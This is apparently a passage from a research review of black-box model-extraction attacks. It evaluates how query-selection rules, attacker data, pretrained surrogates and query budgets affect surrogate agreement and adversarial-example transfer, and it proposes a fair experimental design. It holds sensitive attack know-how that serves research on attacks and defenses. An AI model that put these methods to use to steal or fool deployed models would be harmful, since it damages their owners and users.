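These surrogates are about as accurate as their targets or better, but they can still make different predictions. If the researchers tested both models on the same inputs, the Steak surrogate disagrees with its target on at least 21% of them. The comparison also has no random-query baseline, so it can't show whether the error gap helped.

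The error gap is probably less useful for deep networks. A large network can usually fit all the earlier answers and still give a new input either label. The gap is then close to zero almost everywhere, so the learner would query nearly every input.

The decision-tree experiment had a target model, but Huang, Käding, Mohamadi, Mussmann, Cho and their colleagues all used correct labels and judged their methods mainly by the trained model's accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether the methods improve a surrogate's agreement with the target or its transfer rate. A researcher who owns a target could test this more directly by predicting the effects of several hundred queries and comparing the predictions with the measured changes in the surrogate's boundary.

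### Why effects in a batch don't add up

Attackers often send several queries before retraining, and the effect of one answer depends on the others. On the line with labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, the answer B at 0.49 alone would move the surrogate's boundary from 0.5 to 0.345, and the answer B at 0.51 alone would move it from 0.5 to 0.355. These movements add up to 0.30, but both answers together would move the boundary by only 0.155, because the answer at 0.51 has no further effect once the point at 0.49 is labelled B.

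The kernel formula shows how this depends on similarity. Suppose $\tilde K$ is 1 for each of two queries with itself and $a$ between them, and the surrogate has the same error $e$ at both. A third input has similarity $k$ to each. Either answer alone changes its score by $ke$, and the two together change it by

$$\frac{2ke}{1+a}.$$

Unrelated queries, with $a = 0$, have a combined effect of $2ke$. Near-duplicates with $a = 0.9$ have a combined effect of only $1.05ke$, so the second query adds very little. If $a$ is negative, the combined effect is larger than $2ke$. An estimate based on a single gradient step always gives $2ke$ because the gradients add, so it doesn't account for redundancy between queries. Käding and colleagues' score for a set of images has the same weakness because it adds up the images' separate scores.

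Cho and colleagues saw the effect of redundancy on MNIST. They sorted the candidates by the least disagree metric and divided them into batches of 20. When the network had 100 labels, the batch with the smallest values improved accuracy the most. With 300 labels it no longer did. The images in that batch had become very similar, while those in the eighth batch were more varied.

There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten queries from 1,000 candidates, which is too many to predict the effect of each batch. Most methods therefore add a diversity rule. One of them, BADGE, represents each candidate by the gradient that its predicted label would produce in the network's last layer, then picks a batch of long gradients that point in different directions. Mussmann and colleagues compared BADGE with expected error reduction in 14 experiments. BADGE did better in two, tied in seven, and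 was still running after 14 days in the other five.

An attacker can also avoid batches, because a target model answers almost immediately, whereas people take time to label images. Mohamadi and colleagues can include a new answer by adding one row and one column to the kernel, without retraining the network. On MNIST, choosing each image after seeing the previous label brought accuracy above 94% in the first round and to 96% by the third. Accuracy with batches took longer to level off at about the same figure.

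## Query selection compared with random queries and better data

Predicting a query's effect is worthwhile only if the chosen queries beat random ones, and many attack papers can't show that they do. A new attack often combines a new selection rule with images closer to the target's training data, a bigger query budget, or a surrogate already trained on millions of photographs. The with-and-without comparison that *SoK* recommends for explanations works for query selection too:

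$$\Delta = M(\text{chosen queries}\mid o, K, Q) - M(\text{random queries}\mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ is a measure of success such as agreement or transfer rate, $o$ is the type of output the target returns, $K$ is everything the attacker has before the first query, and $Q$ is the query budget. The difference measures the effect of the selection rule only if $o$, $K$ and $Q$ are the same in both terms.

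### Separating the attacker's data from the choice of queries

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues describe an attacker by its in-distribution data, its data from other sources, and its policy for choosing queries. Their baseline attacker has only a random sample of the target's real training set. It sends every image in the sample to the target, without selection, and trains a surrogate on the soft labels it receives.

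The CIFAR-10 target was 95.54% accurate. The surrogate reached 79.21% with 10% of the real training data, or about 5,000 queries, and 92.09% with 50%, or about 25,000 queries. DFME's surrogate reached only 88.1% with 20 million queries, about 800 times as many. Results were similar for MNLI, a language task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The surrogate reached 77.85% with 10% of the data and 81.94% with 50%, compared with the target's 83.64%.

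The researchers then allowed the attacker as many queries as there were examples in the full training set, and let it use the remaining queries on other inputs, such as random noise, images of house numbers or photographs of other objects. These extra queries improved the result by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by no more than 1.4% when it had half.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that prior data matters more than the query policy. Their evidence for the importance of data is strong, but they tested few policies. They used random choice, DFME's generator and, on three other image datasets, a learned policy from an attack called Knockoff Nets. They didn't test uncertainty sampling or a search for the target's boundary, so we can't tell from their experiments how much those methods add.

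### A target with misleading answers

Photographs of house numbers can help an attacker copy a classifier of animals and vehicles. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this is because the target's answers to unrelated inputs reveal something about its boundary among ordinary ones. For example, if the boundary is a straight line through the origin, the attacker can find its slope by querying anywhere. But if the boundary bends in regions where no ordinary inputs occur, queries there reveal much less about its shape among ordinary inputs.

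To test this, they altered the target so that its answers to unfamiliar inputs were uninformative:

1. The target computes its class probabilities, using a setting that makes it less confident.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the target returns its real answer.
3. Otherwise, the target compares the input with five reference points for each class. It finds the nearest one and returns realistic-looking probabilities for a different class assigned to that point.

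Similar inputs often share a reference point, so the false answers form regions with their own boundaries, and the surrogate wastes capacity learning them. Against this target, the extra queries helped much less. In many cases the attacker did no better than the baseline, which makes no extra queries, and sometimes did worse.

The alteration also affected ordinary images, as the table shows for CIFAR-10.

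| Threshold | Ordinary images given a false answer | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.90 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.95 | 40.5% | 60.4% |

At the stricter thresholds, some of the harm to the attacker may therefore come from false answers to its in-distribution queries. The test is also unsuitable for judging boundary queries. On the decision boundary, two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. The altered target would give a misleading answer to every such query, even an ambiguous but realistic photograph, whereas an ordinary target would not. The experiment shows that attacks using unrelated inputs depend on informative answers, but not that boundary queries are useless when the answers are genuine.

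Confidence is also an unreliable way to recognise in-distribution inputs. With the target's normal probabilities, 59% of random images passed a 90% confidence threshold, compared with 0.00001% under the less confident setting.

### Buying labels from people

Surrogates trained on the same real images were about equally accurate whether they used soft labels, hard labels or the true labels. Shafran and colleagues therefore call the target a "labeling oracle", meaning that it labels the attacker's data but adds little else. Soft labels helped mainly when the attacker had few real images. An attacker with 1% of the training data and many random images reached 47.24% accuracy with soft labels and 26.43% with hard labels. With 10% of the training data, the figures were 82.56% and 81.31%.

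If the target only supplies labels, an attacker could pay people to label the images instead. The researchers put the price of labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at about $2,000 from Google or $2,400 from Amazon. An attack with 20 million queries is cheaper than Amazon's labels only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs only 3,000 labels from the target could pay up to $0.80 for each before exceeding Amazon's price.

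At the earlier price of $0.0001 a query, DFME would cost as much as Google's labels. Querying the target with 3,000 real images would cost 30 cents, while Amazon's human labels for the same images would cost $120. An attacker who has real images therefore still has good reason to query the target, provided the service charges that little.

Human labels are also a poor substitute for the target model's labels when an attacker wants adversarial examples, because people who can recognize a cat in a picture still don't know where the target's boundary between cats and dogs lies.

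### Better images and pretrained surrogates

Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 surrogates for each of three CIFAR-10 targets, so we can compare the effect of selection with the effects of data and pretraining. The table shows agreement with one of the targets, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch that returned hard labels. The CINIC-10 photographs cover the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and a diffusion model produced the generated images.

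| Surrogate and queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, untrained at the start, CIFAR-10 images | 51.01% | 81.05% | 91.41% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CINIC-10 images | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, generated images | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, generated images chosen by active learning | 68.24% | 78.55% | not applicable |

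At 10,000 queries, active learning raised agreement by about 5 points, its largest gain in the study. Replacing the generated images with random CIFAR-10 images raised agreement by nearly 18 points. A thousand real images gave a better surrogate than 45,000 generated ones. Starting with a pretrained ResNet-18 instead of an untrained SimpleNet added 31 points at 1,000 queries and 2 points at 45,000, but the two networks also have different designs, so the gain may not come from pretraining alone.

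These figures measure agreement. The researchers also measured transfer, but the rates were only 0% to 16%, probably because they used DeepFool, which makes very small changes. Their experiments therefore don't show whether better data affects transfer as much as it affects agreement.

Pretraining can also hide what an attacker knows, because someone who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without having a copy of it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point this out in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, which classifies 164 attacks by the attacker's access to queries, the detail in the target's answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of images that only partly resemble the target's training data, which they consider the most realistic case.

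Suya and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ODS-RGF, an attack that guides its queries with four pretrained surrogates. Its developers had compared it with the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran the Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples failed to transfer.

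| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The surrogates reduced the Square Attack's queries by a factor of 20, far more than ODS-RGF's guidance did. These attacks search for adversarial versions of single images and don't train a surrogate on the target's answers, but the same problem can affect tests of query selection. If a downloaded model already produces examples that transfer, an attacker may not need to train one on the target's answers. This won't always work, because examples transfer poorly between some kinds of network.

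### Accuracy is the wrong measure for some attackers

Shafran and colleagues judge surrogates by their accuracy on the original task and do not consider attacks that aim for close agreement with the target. Accuracy is a suitable measure for an attacker who wants to steal a model, but random in-distribution images may be poor at locating the decision boundary that transfer attacks depend on. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants adversarial examples has an easier task than one who wants to match the target's predictions, because the surrogate only needs to share the target's weaknesses.

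Some papers report gains in transfer. BAM transferred better when it searched for low-confidence inputs instead of high-confidence ones, and Li and colleagues' attack transferred better when they ranked candidates instead of choosing them at random. Both comparisons kept the data, surrogate and budget equal, although BAM's had no random baseline.

The ActiveThief experiments, the active-learning tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, and the 2026 comparison with counterfactuals all used the same data, surrogate and budget for selected and random queries. Query selection helped a great deal when the target and surrogate were both linear. On images, it usually changed the surrogate's agreement with the target by a few points, and sometimes lowered it.

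### Several selection rules in one experiment

In *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Schmidl (2021) repeated the ActiveThief comparison with more targets. The targets were five network designs, each trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ten kinds of traffic sign, and they returned hard labels. The surrogate was always a VGG16 network, and the queries were downscaled ImageNet photographs. The table gives averages over the five targets after 10,000 queries.

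| Rule | Agreement: digits | CIFAR-10 | Signs | Transfer: digits | CIFAR-10 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.3% | 56.8% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 51.1% |
| Entropy | 83.1% | 58.9% | 69.6% | 34.1% | 45.6% | 55.9% |
| K-centre | 83.7% | 59.7% | 70.1% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| DFAL | 84.5% | 59.5% | 70.6% | 43.4% | 53.6% | 63.6% |
| DFAL and k-centre | 84.9% | 58.9% | 70.9% | 41.4% | 51.1% | 61.0% |

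Compared with random selection, DFAL, which queries images near the surrogate's boundary, improved agreement by 2 to 3 points and transfer by 12 to 13. If these results hold up, agreement and accuracy greatly understate the value of boundary queries. Random selection came last in all 45 comparisons of agreement, but it beat k-centre on transfer against the VGG19 target, by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on traffic signs.

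The 12-point gain is tentative until someone repeats the experiment. Schmidl doesn't report how much results varied between surrogates trained with the same rule. The transfer rates are also strangely regular. Across all rules and targets, the rate rises by 8 to 12 points in 48 of the 50 comparisons between digits and CIFAR-10 or between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The exceptions are a fall for k-centre against VGG19 and a larger rise for entropy against AlexNet. Separate experiments on such different images would not normally produce such similar differences, and the thesis doesn't explain why these did. ActiveThief used the same rules and the same kind of image pool, but found no transfer advantage over random selection on CIFAR-10.

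*Decreasing Model Stealing Querying for Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis by Psathas at Delft University of Technology, used an easier setting. The attacker chose queries from the target's own training images, for digits and for Fashion-MNIST clothes. With 5,000 to 20,000 queries and five runs per setting, every selection rule gave a more accurate surrogate than random choice, and a mixture of entropy and clustering did best. Selection can therefore help even when all candidates are in-distribution.

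It was less clear how best to choose the starting set. Psathas compared random starting images with images chosen by clustering the untrained surrogate's predictions. Random images worked better on digits, and clustering worked better on clothes. Enlarging the starting set from 1,000 to 5,000 images had little effect on accuracy after 10,000 queries. Despite the thesis's title, Psathas didn't measure transfer. The clothing surrogate was also weak, reaching only 62.52% accuracy when trained on the whole pool.

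### Small budgets and random baselines

Research on active learning with correct labels gives more reason to doubt that selection always helps. Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, found that no single-model method decisively beat entropy-based selection and that some did worse than random sampling. The size of the starting set, the number of labels added per round, and pretraining all affected the results.

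Random sampling is hardest to beat when labels are few. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) compared seven popular methods, including margin, entropy, core-set and BADGE, over five random seeds. On CIFAR-10, almost none beat random sampling with fewer than 500 labels, and none did so reliably with fewer than 100. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) reports that opposite strategies suit small and large budgets, so a selection rule that works well late in an attack may hurt early on.

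Whether a labeling budget is small depends on the task. *A Simple Baseline for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2021) tested several methods on ImageNet, starting from about 26,000 labels. At 64,000 labels, random sampling gave 54.0% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for entropy and 52.5% for core-set. At 128,000, all three were within 0.1 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 64,000 labels is 64 per class, close to the 50 per class at which most methods were still failing on CIFAR-10.

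The benefit of choosing inputs near the boundary also depends on the number of input dimensions. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) compared labeling randomly chosen inputs with labeling the inputs closest to the learner's boundary, using 100 different starting sets for each dataset. For budgets up to a quarter of the number of dimensions (196 labels for a 784-pixel digit image), choosing inputs near the boundary usually gave a higher error than choosing at random over a large part of that range.

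Most attacks on image classifiers use thousands of queries, so these failures mainly affect their first rounds. They still matter because every later choice depends on the surrogate trained in those rounds. One remedy is to choose the early queries without using the surrogate's predictions. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) groups the nodes of a graph by their internal representations and queries a varied selection from the groups. This method beat random choice, and its advantage grew as the query limit shrank. In 100 runs on one dataset, its small selections covered more classes than random ones, but with more queries, both covered every class. The method also beat entropy, margin and k-centre on all the study's datasets.

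An attacker can also train the surrogate on images it never queries. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) tested semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. With up to 2,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, the best results came from semi-supervised learning with the images to label chosen at random. Choosing them with a selection rule instead gave worse results.

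Learning from unlabelled images also works for copying models. In a comparison compiled by Oliynyk and colleagues, an attack by Jagielski and colleagues that used this approach reached 91.39% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 soft-label queries. The attacker had the target's original training images, so this result again depends on good data. Attackers with such data may gain more by training on all of it than by carefully choosing which images to query.

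### Designing a fair test

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) concerns language models, but its setup is a useful example of a fair test. It gives six attacks the same query budget. The attacks use a shared pool of queries, except for those that construct their own. Each comparison trains new surrogates and scores them on the same held-out data, separately for capability, similarity to the target and output quality.

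A test of boundary queries on image classifiers could compare random choice, a diversity rule, entropy and DFAL. Every rule would use the same target, label type, batch size and retraining schedule, and any validation queries would count toward the budget. In each repeat, all four rules would begin with the same random starting set. To compare selection with the attacker's other advantages, the test would run each rule with in-distribution and unrelated images, and with pretrained and untrained surrogates, for a total of 16 combinations. Adding a fifth rule that picks the candidates farthest from the boundary would help show whether closeness itself matters, as the reversed search did for BAM.

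The researcher would then plot agreement and transfer rate against the number of queries, for example at 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The point at zero shows how a pretrained surrogate performs without any queries to the target. The transfer rate should include only images that the target classifies correctly before they are altered, and the limit on pixel changes should be the same for every query-selection rule.

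Transfer also depends on how long the adversarial attack runs. Suya and colleagues found that one attack's transfer rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. The altered images fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before transfer stopped improving, so stopping at that point would have understated the rate. Against an adversarially trained target, however, transfer peaked after about ten iterations. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off and comparing them by computing time instead of iterations.

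Repeated runs are essential for both the random baseline and the selection rules. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the published performance of random sampling varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. The largest average gain in the ActiveThief image tests was 1.8 points. If retraining noise and different starting sets together give repeated runs a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of that size equals two standard errors of the difference with ten runs per rule. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 20 runs per rule.

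The same review suggests two ways to summarise a curve. One is to divide the area under it by the area under the random curve, over a stated range of budgets. The other is to divide the number of labels a rule needs to reach a given performance by the number random sampling needs. On CIFAR-10, ActiveThief's k-centre rule reached 64.20% agreement with 10,000 queries. Interpolating between the paper's results for random choice at 10,000 and 15,000 queries suggests that random choice would need about 10,400 to match this. The ratio is therefore about 0.96, or 4% fewer queries.

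That share can change along the curve, and it can't be calculated at levels that one of the rules never reaches. A rule may also save many queries on transfer and almost none on agreement, so each measure needs its own curve. For an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, the start of both curves is more useful than an average over 10,000, which could hide that a rule does worse than random early on.
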